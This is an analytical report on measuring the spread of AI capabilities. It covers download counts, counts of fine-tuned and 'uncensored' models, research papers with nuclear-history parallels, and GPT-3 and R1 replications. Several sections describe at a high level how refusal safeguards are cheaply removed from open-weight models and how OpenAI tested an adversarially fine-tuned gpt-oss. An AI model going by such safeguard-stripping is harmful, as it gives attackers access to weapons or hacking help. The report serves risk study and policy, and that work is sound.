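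Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* reports that all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small encoder for comparing sentences, had 255.4 million downloads in 30 days, based on a snapshot from July 9, 2026. Only one of the ten most downloaded models generated text. A day later, *AI Trends 2026-07* (2026), an automatically generated list, recorded 362,300 downloads for GLM-5.2, the model that Hugging Face's staff used to analyse the July break-in. The encoder had about 700 times as many downloads, although it cannot generate text and so cannot write exploits. GLM-5.2's count later rose to 2.77 million, still about 1% of the encoder's.

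Comparing only models built for the same job removes much of this problem, but popularity can still be a poor guide to performance. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 500 models that classify a text's sentiment, using nearly 80,000 human annotations, and found that the more popular models were not necessarily better. One reason may be that users have little reliable information, because about 88% of model authors overstated their models' performance. Sentiment models are cheap and easy to replace, so people may choose a large language model more carefully.

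There is a more relevant example from hacking. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025. In its first month, the model had only 10% as many Hugging Face downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, and less than 5% as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss. CAISI's hacking tests put the three models in a different order:

| Model | First-month downloads | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
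|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Most | 42.2% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Fewer than half of gpt-oss's | 26.7% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | A tenth of R1's | 50.5% | 40.0% |

The least downloaded of the three models ranked first on one test and second on the other. An analyst who monitored only the most popular new models would have studied R1, the weakest of the three at hacking, before Kimi.

### Who is downloading, and what for?

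The other tests are whether an indicator identifies the actors of concern, whether it shows use, and whether it changes early enough to serve as a warning. An example with invented numbers shows how repeat downloads make those actors harder to identify.

Suppose 20 companies use a small encoder in their automated tests, and each company's system downloads it 50 times a day. In the same month, 300 groups each download and keep one copy of a new model that can break into corporate networks.

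| Measure | Small encoder | Dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Public count, first 30 days | 30,000 | 300 |
| One download per user per day, first 30 days | 600 | 300 |
| Different users | 20 | 300 |
| Public count, next 30 days | 30,000 | 0 |

The encoder leads by 100 to 1 in the public count and still leads by 2 to 1 after the daily limit is applied. The dangerous model ranks first only by number of different users, which Hugging Face's public statistics don't include. An age limit would help if the encoder were more than a year old, but not if it were new. In the second month, the dangerous model's 30-day count drops to zero, although all 300 groups still have the model.

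Even an exact count of 300 groups would not show whether they were security companies or criminals. Publishers on one of Hugging Face's enterprise plans can get logs of individual requests, which might help with an investigation. The logs would help less if a group hides its IP address or gets its copy elsewhere.

Download counts are also a poor measure of use. Friedman notes that a model may be downloaded and never run, or downloaded once and used to answer billions of requests. Repeated downloads often reflect how an organisation has set up its computers. One that starts a new server for every job may download a model constantly, while one that keeps the file on disk can use it heavily without downloading it again. A criminal group that wants to leave few traces has good reason to keep the file on disk.

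Download counts cannot warn of an open release, because downloads begin only when the model is released. They might give some warning of misuse, since an attacker needs time to get a model working and choose a target. But a surge looks the same whether the downloads come from attackers or curious programmers, and most widely discussed new models cause a surge.

### The case for counting downloads

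Downloads are still useful for showing which models developers are building on. A company usually has to download a model to use it in a product, so the counts will change if thousands of companies switch from one model family to another. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks open models, uses cumulative Hugging Face downloads as its main signal of adoption. It also uses records of derivative models and adoption data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. A trend that appears in all three sources is more convincing than a trend in downloads alone, though all three mainly reflect ordinary developers.

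Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that downloads are at best a proxy for use, but argue that corrected download counts are the most comprehensive long-run record available. They recommend using the counts to study broad trends and relative popularity. In the revised version of their paper, they warn against treating national shares of downloads as a measure of geopolitical strength.

Government bodies have used downloads in roughly this way. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, cited them in its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek as evidence that adoption of Chinese models had grown greatly since R1. CAISI's later comparison of Kimi K2 Thinking with R1 and gpt-oss was better designed than most, because it compared large language models at the same age, and none of them had had years to accumulate automated traffic. It is reasonable evidence that few developers took up Kimi in its first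 month, but it doesn't help much in judging the risk from those who did.

Comparing downloads between whole model families requires more care. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* reports that five Qwen3 models had more downloads in one December than all the models it tracked from OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax combined. The largest of the five has 8 billion parameters. Qwen's lead therefore shows that developers like its small models, which helps in deciding which publisher to approach about safeguards, but it is weak evidence about who has the strongest open model for hacking.

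### Which forecasts go wrong?

Public download counts are usually higher than the number of groups that have a capability, and the 20-to-1 ratio between public and corrected totals gives an idea of how much higher. The counts can be too low for a model that spreads mainly through other sites or private copies, which is why estimates for China are likely to be too low.

Forecasts based on download counts tend to overestimate how fast a capability is spreading when automated traffic is growing. If coding agents fetch the same files twice as often, downloads rise even though no new group has gained the capability. A forecaster who waits for a dangerous model to reach the top of the download rankings will be much too late. The AI Wire reports that no model published in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded by August, and that 13 of the 25 dated from 2022.

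People may mistake falling download counts for evidence that a capability has stopped spreading. Monthly downloads of a model may decline because everyone who wanted it already has it, or because people have moved to a better one. If Hugging Face removes a dangerous model, downloads there stop at once, but copies would still be in circulation. A government that had asked for the removal might wrongly conclude that it had contained the capability.

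Download counts also underestimate a capability's spread when people get access to it by routes other than open release. If only closed models have the capability, there are no downloads to count, however many people use it.

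## What does the number of modified models show?

Counts of published modified models come closer to measuring use than download counts do, because publishing a modified version takes at least some work with the model, while someone who downloads a model may never open the file. How much these counts show about danger depends on what the modifications do. A modification can give a model a harmful ability, stop it from refusing to use one it already has, or just make the file smaller.

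### How models get descendants

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. A law firm, for example, might fine-tune a general model on contracts. This costs far less than the original training because the model can already handle language. A cheaper version trains only a small add-on file, called an adapter, and leaves the original weights unchanged. Merging and quantization also produce modified models, but without any training. Merging combines the weights of several models, and quantization compresses a model by storing its weights less precisely.

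People who upload a modified model to Hugging Face can record which model it came from, and these records form family trees. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses them to map the 1.86 million models then on the site. One example is IBM's Granite 3.1, a language model with 146 descendants over five generations. It has 18 direct children: 13 compressed copies and five fine-tuned versions. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have descendants of their own. Some other families extend for nearly 40 generations.

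The trees include only the parents that uploaders choose to name. A child model's description is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives have automatically generated text. In 15% of the parent–child pairs that Laufer and colleagues could compare, the child had a different licence, often a looser one. Google's Gemma licence restricts what people may do with the model, but uploaders who replaced it most often chose licences without such restrictions.

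Compressed copies make up many of the listings, but in Longpre and colleagues' corrected data they received only 4% of downloads, compared with 21% for fine-tuned models.

### Counting models that no longer refuse

Making an open-weight model stop refusing harmful requests is cheap. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that removed most of a large model's safeguards in 2024 for under $200. By 2026, the job could take a few minutes on an inexpensive laptop, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*.

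People usually call these modified models "uncensored", and three research teams have tried to count them. Sokhansanj searched the names, tags and descriptions of models on Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored" and "roleplay". *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier to infer from a model's training data and related models whether it is uncensored. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the security company 10a Labs, used GPT-5 to sort 17,727 search results into originals, copies and false hits.

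| Study | Data up to | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | Any language model without safeguards, even if it never had them |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Language models that match the search words, including copies |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 3,471 | Original modified models published since January 2024 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,360 | The same originals plus 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets |

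The last two rows come from the same data, so including copies and related files more than triples the count. The definition matters even more for downloads. Lin and colleagues' average of 15,461 downloads per model implies a total of about 179 million, four times Sokhansanj's 43 million. But about 40% of the larger figure comes from seven ordinary releases, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, that had few safeguards to begin with and that no outsider had modified.

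Labels are also unreliable. Lin and colleagues tested simple keyword matching on models whose status they already knew. It was right 74% of the time, compared with 99% for their classifier. 10a Labs did not check GPT-5's sorting against human judgment.

Most of these models work as labeled. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Size made no consistent difference, and a model with 14 billion parameters ranked sixth, ahead of many larger ones.

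Growth in the count can also be misleading, because a slowdown can reverse within months. Sokhansanj saw new uncensored models slowing down by mid-2025 and suggested that developers were releasing fewer notable models to modify. A few months later, a programmer published a tool that automates uncensoring. 10a Labs found that output rose from about 89 original uncensored models a month to about 338, and that the number of accounts making them rose from roughly 640 to 1,055.

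It is less clear whether this surge led people to use more uncensored models. 10a Labs also searched GitHub, a site for sharing software, and found 1,643 applications built around such models. The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025, but the acceleration began in mid-2025, before the tool existed. 10a Labs attributes the acceleration to software that lets people install a model with one command. A delayed effect from the tool is still possible, because the data end only a few months after its release.

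### When the modified model is the harmful tool

Counting modified models is most informative for sexual deepfakes. A general image generator can't reliably draw a particular student because it has no pictures of her to work from, but fine-tuning it on her photographs adds that ability. The resulting file often carries her name and has little purpose beyond making deepfakes of her, so the count measures something close to the harm itself. It also matters less who has the file, because almost anyone who has it can use it.

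*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 model variants tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. People had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022. Some depicted people who were hardly public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. A consumer computer can produce such a variant in as little as 15 minutes.

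New uploads also rose when the technology improved. They jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, an image generator that people can adapt cheaply, and reached almost 2,400 a month by December.

Hawkins and colleagues manually labelled 15,349 variants of Flux and an older generator, Stable Diffusion. About 2,080 were deepfake models, and 96% of these targeted women. Only 197 of the deepfake models were on Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing site, so an analyst who searched only there would have missed about nine-tenths of them.

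These figures are limited because the researchers relied on names and descriptions and, for ethical reasons, did not generate any images. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", but Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to hide what a model was for. The total also isn't a count of victims or uploaders, because several variants can depict the same person and one user uploaded 975.

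A change in platform rules can quickly change the count. In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people, citing new laws and pressure from payment processors, as 404 Media reported in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Users had saved copies, and by July more than 5,000 of the banned models were on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. People were mostly moving old files, but the problem would have seemed to be disappearing to someone counting models only on Civitai, and growing rapidly to someone counting only on Hugging Face. The ban may still have reduced casual access, since 5,000 is a small part of what Civitai had hosted.

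The number of publicly shared models can be lowest for the most harmful material. Modified open-weight image models are the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Yet Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed for realistic depictions of minors. Civitai enforces a ban on such models and reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models for abuse material. People may therefore have these models even when the site's moderation keeps the public count at zero.

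Newer tools may also make it unnecessary to build a separate model for each target. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* describes a 2026 study by the nonprofit AI Forensics. The nonprofit tested popular image tools that run on Hugging Face's own service and found that some can produce sexual deepfakes. Someone who alters a photograph with such a tool does not increase the number of modified models.

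### Unlocking an ability and adding one

Removing a model's refusals doesn't add to its knowledge. If a model refuses a question about growing a dangerous virus, the modified version can answer only with knowledge the original already had, which could be a great deal or almost nothing. Developers sometimes filter dangerous material out of the training data so that removing refusals exposes less. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that filtering has greatly reduced some models' knowledge of biological threats but had little effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss.

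An attacker who wants abilities the model lacks has to add them through further training. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested both kinds of modification on the larger version. It made one version that no longer refused requests, and others with extra training in biology or hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes these tests, which assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one further.

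Refusals fell to nearly zero, with no loss of general ability. Biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing and partly because it had become more capable. The released model scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused them all, while the modified version scored higher than the human experts. But the model remained worse than the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill.

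The extra training hardly helped with hacking. Scores on professional-level practice challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and no version could break into the simulated networks without hints. The original model had never refused a hacking test, so the training had no refusals to remove, though the model might have refused a request to attack a real company. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon.

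In OpenAI's own tests, the modified versions were weaker overall than o3, one of its closed models at the time, although they were about equal to it in external biology tests. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the modified model did not reach the "High" risk level in either field.

The results call for caution partly because OpenAI was judging a model it wanted to release. More importantly, Wallace and colleagues used a fairly simple harness and acknowledge that a better one might have improved the model's performance. The finding that extra training adds little also may not apply to newer models, which have largely overcome the weaknesses that held gpt-oss back in hacking.

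Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards have appeared since its release. A count of modified models includes all of these, although they mostly unlock the same abilities. It leaves out the versions with extra training in biology and hacking, because OpenAI never published them. A state agency or criminal group that trained its own hacking model would have at least as much reason to keep it private.

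### When the count leads, lags or misses the spread

For models that no longer refuse harmful requests, the first version that works well matters far more than the total number. Before it appears, an actor has to remove the safeguards itself or find a way around them. Afterwards, it only has to download a file. A more useful indicator would record, for each strong open-weight model, the date of the first version that reliably complies and still works well. The totals mostly reflect weaker models. In 10a Labs' data, 41% of the entries have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that runs on a laptop. A model that small may agree to write an exploit but fail to produce one that works.

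The first modified version of a model always appears after the original weights are released. Skilled groups that can remove safeguards themselves already have the capability by then, so the number of modified models is a lagging indicator for them. It can still give some warning before misuse by novices who need a ready-made copy. If the original model rarely refuses requests, nobody needs a modified version, and the count misses the spread entirely.

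The number of modified models also misses access to closed models, which have no public derivatives. Distillation may leave a misleading record, because a family tree shows which model's weights were the starting point but not which model's answers were used in training. A model that learned to hack from a closed system's answers could appear as an ordinary descendant of Qwen.

The number of modified models also doesn't identify dangerous actors, because security researchers, novelists and extortionists all have uses for a model that doesn't refuse. The applications on GitHub are a little more informative because their descriptions usually state a purpose. 10a Labs classified 25% of them as explicitly malicious, including tools for fraud and malware, and the rest as ambiguous. This is evidence of what programmers are building, but an application's page doesn't show whether anyone has used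 it against a victim.

The number of copies is most useful for judging whether a model can still be withdrawn. The originals in 10a Labs' data have an average of 2.4 compressed copies each, usually under other people's accounts. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models on Hugging Face were also on at least one of five other platforms. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. One of these accounts, which had 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face, which lowered the count but did not withdraw the models.

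## Do counts of research papers track capability?

Downloads and modified versions of a model appear only after its developer releases it. Research papers can appear earlier, while a method is still experimental, and they list their authors. Ding's objection that innovation measures overlook how far a technology spreads also applies to papers. A more basic doubt is whether people with dangerous capabilities publish what matters.

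### The case for counting papers

A published method saves other people from discovering it themselves. The early history of the atomic bomb is a good test because historians can now trace the effects of particular papers. In April 1939, Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris reported that a uranium nucleus releases three to four neutrons when it splits (the true value is about 2.5). Each neutron might split another nucleus, so a chain reaction looked possible. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, found that this report persuaded physicists in Britain and Germany to approach their governments, and official research programmes followed.

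Another paper spread a technique for calculating the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. It was published by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Birmingham. The historian David Holloway recounts in *David Holloway’s Interview*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, that two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, used the paper to work out that a bomb might need only 10 kilograms of uranium. Peierls also built on it in a secret memorandum with Otto Frisch that led Britain towards its own bomb project.

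Papers also show who has expertise. In 1945 many Western officers and politicians thought the Soviet Union was too backward to build a bomb for many years, according to a 1995 review of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books, but it tested its first bomb four years later. Analysts at Rand, an American research organisation, read Soviet papers from 1939 and 1940 and concluded that Soviet nuclear physics had been as advanced as any country's, as Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* reports. They may have overrated Soviet equipment. They described a cyclotron, a machine for accelerating particles, as working before 1940, but Holloway found that it did not run normally until the end of 1940.

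The Rand analysts learned this by reading the papers. In a count, Joliot's report and Peierls's calculation would each have added one.

### Why fission papers disappeared

Some American physicists wanted to keep fission research from Germany. In June 1940 one of them, Gregory Breit, began asking journal editors to send him papers on the subject before printing them. His committee mailed each paper to experts for comment, approved the harmless ones and held back the rest. Within weeks it controlled what American scientists published about fission, without government involvement. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, write that papers on atomic topics had disappeared from the journals by the end of that year.

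Paper counts can fall because research has become secret. In the early 1940s, a count of American papers on nuclear physics would have suggested that the Americans were losing interest. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover the spontaneous fission of uranium in 1940, found no new papers on the subject in American journals and correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to say that the Soviet Union needed one too.

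Flerov's letter probably had less effect than popular accounts suggest. According to Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026), Stalin promptly set up a bomb programme in response. But it is unclear whether he ever saw the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. On September 28, 1942, five months after the letter, Stalin ordered uranium research to resume. His intelligence services had already received a British report in October 1941 concluding that a bomb was feasible, but Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap.

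Soviet papers on nuclear physics also dwindled, but for a different reason. Most Soviet physicists had moved to war work in 1941, and the government had suspended nuclear research. The invasion kept Zeldovich and Khariton from publishing their critical-mass calculation. An American who applied Flerov's reasoning to Soviet journals in early 1942 would have inferred a secret bomb project that did not yet exist.

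So silence is evidence of a secret project only if it would be less likely without one. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% belief that a project exists, and thinks that silence is 90% likely if it does and 30% likely if it doesn't. After observing silence, the analyst should raise the probability to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 43%.

If the war would probably have stopped publication anyway, so that silence is 80% likely even without a project, the answer is only 22%.

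A lack of published papers is also weak evidence of how far a project has got. Holloway recalls in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that American estimates of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb differed widely in the late 1940s. The United States learned of the August 1949 Soviet test from a long-range detection system that it had set up just in time.

### What AI laboratories hold back

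AI companies have also delayed papers. By rough outside estimates, OpenAI probably delayed its paper on GPT-3, its 2020 language model, by about four months, and DeepMind probably delayed its paper on Gopher, a larger model, by about nine months. Both companies seem to have waited partly to understand or reduce the possible harms before others got similar models.

Such delays distort any comparison based on publication dates:

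gap between papers = true gap + follower's delay − leader's delay

Differences in publication delay can make a follower look much closer to the leader than it is. If the follower trains a comparable model 12 months after the leader, but the leader waits nine months to publish and the follower waits one, their papers appear only four months apart.

A 2022 forecast that leading laboratories would publish less looks right so far. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, training data and the computing power used, citing both competition and safety.

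A count of papers barely changes when researchers leave important results out of their reports, because the incomplete reports are still counted. Even one missing result can matter a great deal. In 1940 Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson, at Columbia University, found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a nuclear reactor. Their university persuaded Fermi to keep the measurement secret. German scientists measured carbon's absorption incorrectly and gave up on it. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough. Weart thinks that publishing the carbon figure might have changed the course of the war.

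An analyst today could imitate Flerov by watching for researchers or topics that suddenly disappear from a laboratory's publications, but this would produce many false alarms. Companies have commercial reasons to stop publishing about anything that gives them an advantage, dangerous or not, so silence from an AI company is weaker evidence of dangerous work than silence from American universities was in 1942.

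### Skill that papers leave out

Even a complete paper may not be enough to work from, because the work may depend on tacit knowledge. This is skill that people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down, such as knowing why an experiment keeps failing. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that nuclear weapons design relies so heavily on tacit knowledge that a country could partly lose the ability to do it if it did not replace its experienced designers. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has similarly argued that state and terrorist biological weapons programmes struggled because written protocols did not give them the laboratory skills or teamwork they needed.

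The Soviet bomb project shows how much work can remain even with excellent instructions. In June 1945, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos, supplied a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, far more than a journal would have printed. The first Soviet bomb was largely a copy, but it wasn't tested until August 1949. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, had initially aimed for 1947. His team had to shut down its first plutonium reactor for a year, and it had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Scientists on the project also rechecked everything in Fuchs's description in case it contained mistakes or deliberate errors.

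A lack of skill explains only part of the delay. The war had devastated the country, and in August 1945 those running the project did not know where its uranium would come from. Kovalchuk and colleagues estimate that intelligence saved about a year. But they work at the Kurchatov Institute, and Holloway describes a bitter dispute in Russia over whether scientists or spies deserve the credit.

AI models may now supply some of the skill that papers leave out. The evidence in biology is mixed, since models have helped non-experts more with written protocols than with laboratory work. The case is stronger in software, because much of the skill is writing and fixing code. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) cites recent systems that automate programming, scientific discovery and whole AI research projects.

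If models do fill this gap, old papers become more useful to people who could not previously follow them. A method published in 2020 might become practical for a small criminal group in 2026, and the number of capable actors would grow without anyone publishing a new paper.

### What papers show about access to models

Papers are better evidence of which models researchers use, and where. Dong and colleagues examined 74,029 papers published between 2018 and June 2026 in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing. They had a language model list every AI model used in each paper, then checked 100 papers by hand and found the lists about 95% accurate.

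Since 2023, 47.8% of the papers have used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 53.6% have used an open-weight language model, and many have used both. OpenAI's models appear in 95% of the papers that used one of these closed models. Download counts don't include any of this closed-model use.

The audit also measures how use spreads between institutions with the Gini index, which is 0 if every institution has an equal share and close to 1 if one institution has nearly everything. For closed models, the index fell from 0.98 in 2021 to about 0.82 in 2026. That is close to the level for older models such as BERT, which has stayed near 0.81. Part of the remaining inequality probably exists because some universities publish far more papers than others. The index was still 0.90 for open-weight models with more than 70 billion parameters. Their files are as easy to find as those of smaller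 models, but fewer institutions can run them.

The national figures suggest that researchers can get around restrictions on hosted access. About 68% of the papers credited to China used open-weight models, but more than half used a closed model from one of the three American companies, none of which officially offers its models in mainland China. The audit divides credit for a paper among its authors' countries, so a co-author abroad may sometimes have provided access. The audit cannot show how often that happened, or how often researchers used an intermediary.

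Richer countries also tend to use open-weight models in a larger share of their papers. In each year since 2023, a share 10 percentage points higher was associated with 20–33% higher income per person. The link with closed models was weaker, which makes sense if researchers can pay for a hosted service without buying processors. These are correlations, and richer countries differ in many other ways.

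The audit is a limited indicator of dangerous capability. It covers language research, and the median open-weight model in it has only 8 billion parameters. It records whether models are used, but not how heavily. Providers also block some requests about biological and chemical weapons, so the audit may miss legitimate research in those fields.

Papers name their authors, so unlike download counts, they help identify universities or state laboratories with relevant expertise, at least until those institutions stop publishing. They don't help identify criminal groups, which have no reason to publish.

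A paper is also evidence only of past access. About a third of the papers that used a major closed model used at least one that its provider has since shut down. Slow publication adds a further lag. Most of the recent papers at the main conferences use large language models, but two leading journals still have more papers using BERT-era models than large language models. Dong and colleagues suggest that the journals' longer publishing process may explain this.

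Total output is an even worse guide to capability. The archive grew by about 6,400 papers a year from 2018 to 2022 and by about 12,000 a year after that. Some of this growth reflects greater interest in the field, but AI also helps people write. Dong and colleagues cite a finding that scientists who use language models publish over 30% more. Like automated downloads, AI-assisted writing raises the count without giving a new group any dangerous capability.

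### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

Even a count limited to papers on hacking would mix research that makes attacks easier with research that prevents them. In 2020 Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued that which side gains more from published AI research depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, whether each side can use it, and whether defenders have a remedy they can apply widely. Security researchers often publish software flaws because a patch can remove them. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI researchers should not assume publication favors defenders in the same way, since many kinds of misuse have no equivalent of a patch.

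It can be hard to judge at the time what others would have discovered anyway. In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked Joliot's group to hold back its results on neutrons. The group refused, partly because it believed laboratories everywhere were working on the question and would publish first. Weart found that only one other group, at Columbia, was doing a similar experiment, and it had already agreed to wait. Joliot's decision therefore probably brought the British and German programmes forward. But German and Soviet scientists already knew about fission, so secrecy might have caused only a limited delay.

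In hacking, a paper on a new way to find flaws may favour attackers at first, then defenders once they have used it to find and patch flaws in their own software. If the researchers warn software makers first and publish after most users have installed the patch, the paper adds little danger but still raises the count.

Szilard proposed a compromise in which fission researchers would share sensitive papers privately with a limited number of colleagues and publish them later with the original dates. Breit later put a version of this into practice. If AI laboratories did the same with dangerous findings, defenders could prepare early, but counts of public papers would exclude the work until its publication, then rise suddenly.

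## What do replication attempts show, and what do they miss?

A successful replication is stronger evidence of production capacity than a paper, because the team has trained a matching model. Replications are also easy to count, since teams usually announce them. But most developers that catch up with a leading model never set out to replicate it, so a count of replications misses them.

### Who caught up with GPT-3?

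The most detailed case is GPT-3, the language model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI announced in May 2020 and offered only as a hosted service. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) traces how other organisations came to have comparable models. GPT-3 is weak by today's standards, but enough time has passed to see who matched it and how.

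Cottier distinguishes four ways a model can spread. In open publication, the developer makes the model available. Replication, which he defines strictly, requires a new model that starts from random weights, has an identical architecture (the layout of the network) and scores within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks. In incremental research, a team makes a fairly small change to an existing method and gets a comparable or better result. In multiple discovery, two groups reach the same result independently.

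DeepMind finished training Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, in December 2020, seven months after GPT-3's announcement. Meta's OPT-175B, the first successful replication by a team that had said it aimed to replicate GPT-3, came 23 months after the announcement. The table shows some of the models that other organisations announced in the meantime.

| Announced | Model | Developer | Declared attempt to replicate GPT-3? |
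|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | HyperClova | Naver | No |
| August 2021 | Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | No |
| October 2021 | Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | No |
| December 2021 | Gopher | DeepMind | No |
| December 2021 | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu | No |
| February 2022 | GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | Yes, but it fell short |
| April 2022 | PaLM | Google | No |
| May 2022 | OPT-175B | Meta | Yes |

Cottier counted nine models of GPT-3's class that came from incremental research before OPT-175B, though he was unsure whether HyperClova was as good as GPT-3. An analyst who counted only successful replications would have found none until May 2022 and dated the spread 16 months too late. Counting every announced model would have been better but still late, because DeepMind kept Gopher secret for a year.

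The 23-month figure also depends on how close to GPT-3's accuracy a model had to come for Cottier to count it as a replication. OPT-175B only just qualified, as it was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on average over 14 benchmarks. Cottier calls the threshold somewhat arbitrary and chose it partly because Meta had described the two models as comparable. With a threshold of 1%, no model would have counted as a replication of GPT-3 by the time he finished his study.

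### What it took to match GPT-3

Replications do give a good idea of what it takes to build a model. These are Cottier's estimates, with his 90% ranges:

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| Total computing cost, with trial and error | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
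| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Most of the fall in cost came from better processors. The chips Meta used could be up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's. Researchers had also published software for training very large models, which saved later teams from writing their own.

The cost also depends on who is doing the training. Cottier's simple model of a project's computing bill amounts to

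cost = *K* × *Q* × *p* × *D* / *U*

Here *Q* is the amount of computation in the final training run, and *p* is the list price for renting it. *U* is the fraction of the processors' theoretical speed the team achieves, and *D* is the fraction of the list price it pays. *K* is the project's total computation, including experiments and failed runs, as a multiple of the final run.

At 2022 prices, *Q* × *p* for GPT-3 was about $820,000. A top laboratory with its own processors might have *K* = 2, *D* = 0.3 and *U* = 0.5, and would pay about $1 million. A less experienced team that rents its processors might have *K* = 5, *D* = 0.63 and *U* = 0.3, and would pay about $8.6 million. Cottier thought that four people with two years of relevant experience between them could succeed on a budget of about $10 million.

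Google and DeepMind already had plenty of money and skill. Cottier thinks they took as long as they did because they hadn't realized how useful such models were or how predictably making them bigger would improve them. Iulia Turc, a former software engineer at Google Research, told him that laboratories like Google clearly had the resources even before OpenAI did, but that she wasn't sure it would have been a priority. Cottier estimates that without OpenAI's papers, it would have taken another six months, with a range of one to 18, for anyone else to discover either the capability or the scaling laws behind it.

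EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, is a less clear case. Replicating GPT-3 was its founding goal, but its largest model had 20 billion parameters and used about 30% of GPT-3's training computation. CoreWeave, a cloud company, lent it the processors for free. Sid Black, the main contributor, told Cottier that the group could probably have replicated GPT-3 if CoreWeave had offered more processors. He later put the chance at 40–50%, and Cottier was sceptical. A former participant has said that the group could have gone further and stopped partly by choice. So a group that doesn't attempt a replication, or stops early, isn't necessarily incapable of one. It may have other priorities, or concerns about what it would be releasing.

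### What did the R1 reproductions reproduce?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. DeepSeek published the weights and described the method, but did not release the training data or code. The central step was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training reinforces the reasoning that led to correct ones. Within days, people announced that they had reproduced R1.

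The best-known of these projects was TinyZero, by Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley. They used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model began checking its own attempts and trying alternatives, much as DeepSeek had reported of its own model, and the run cost less than $30. Some news outlets then ran headlines saying that a Berkeley team had recreated DeepSeek's model for $30.

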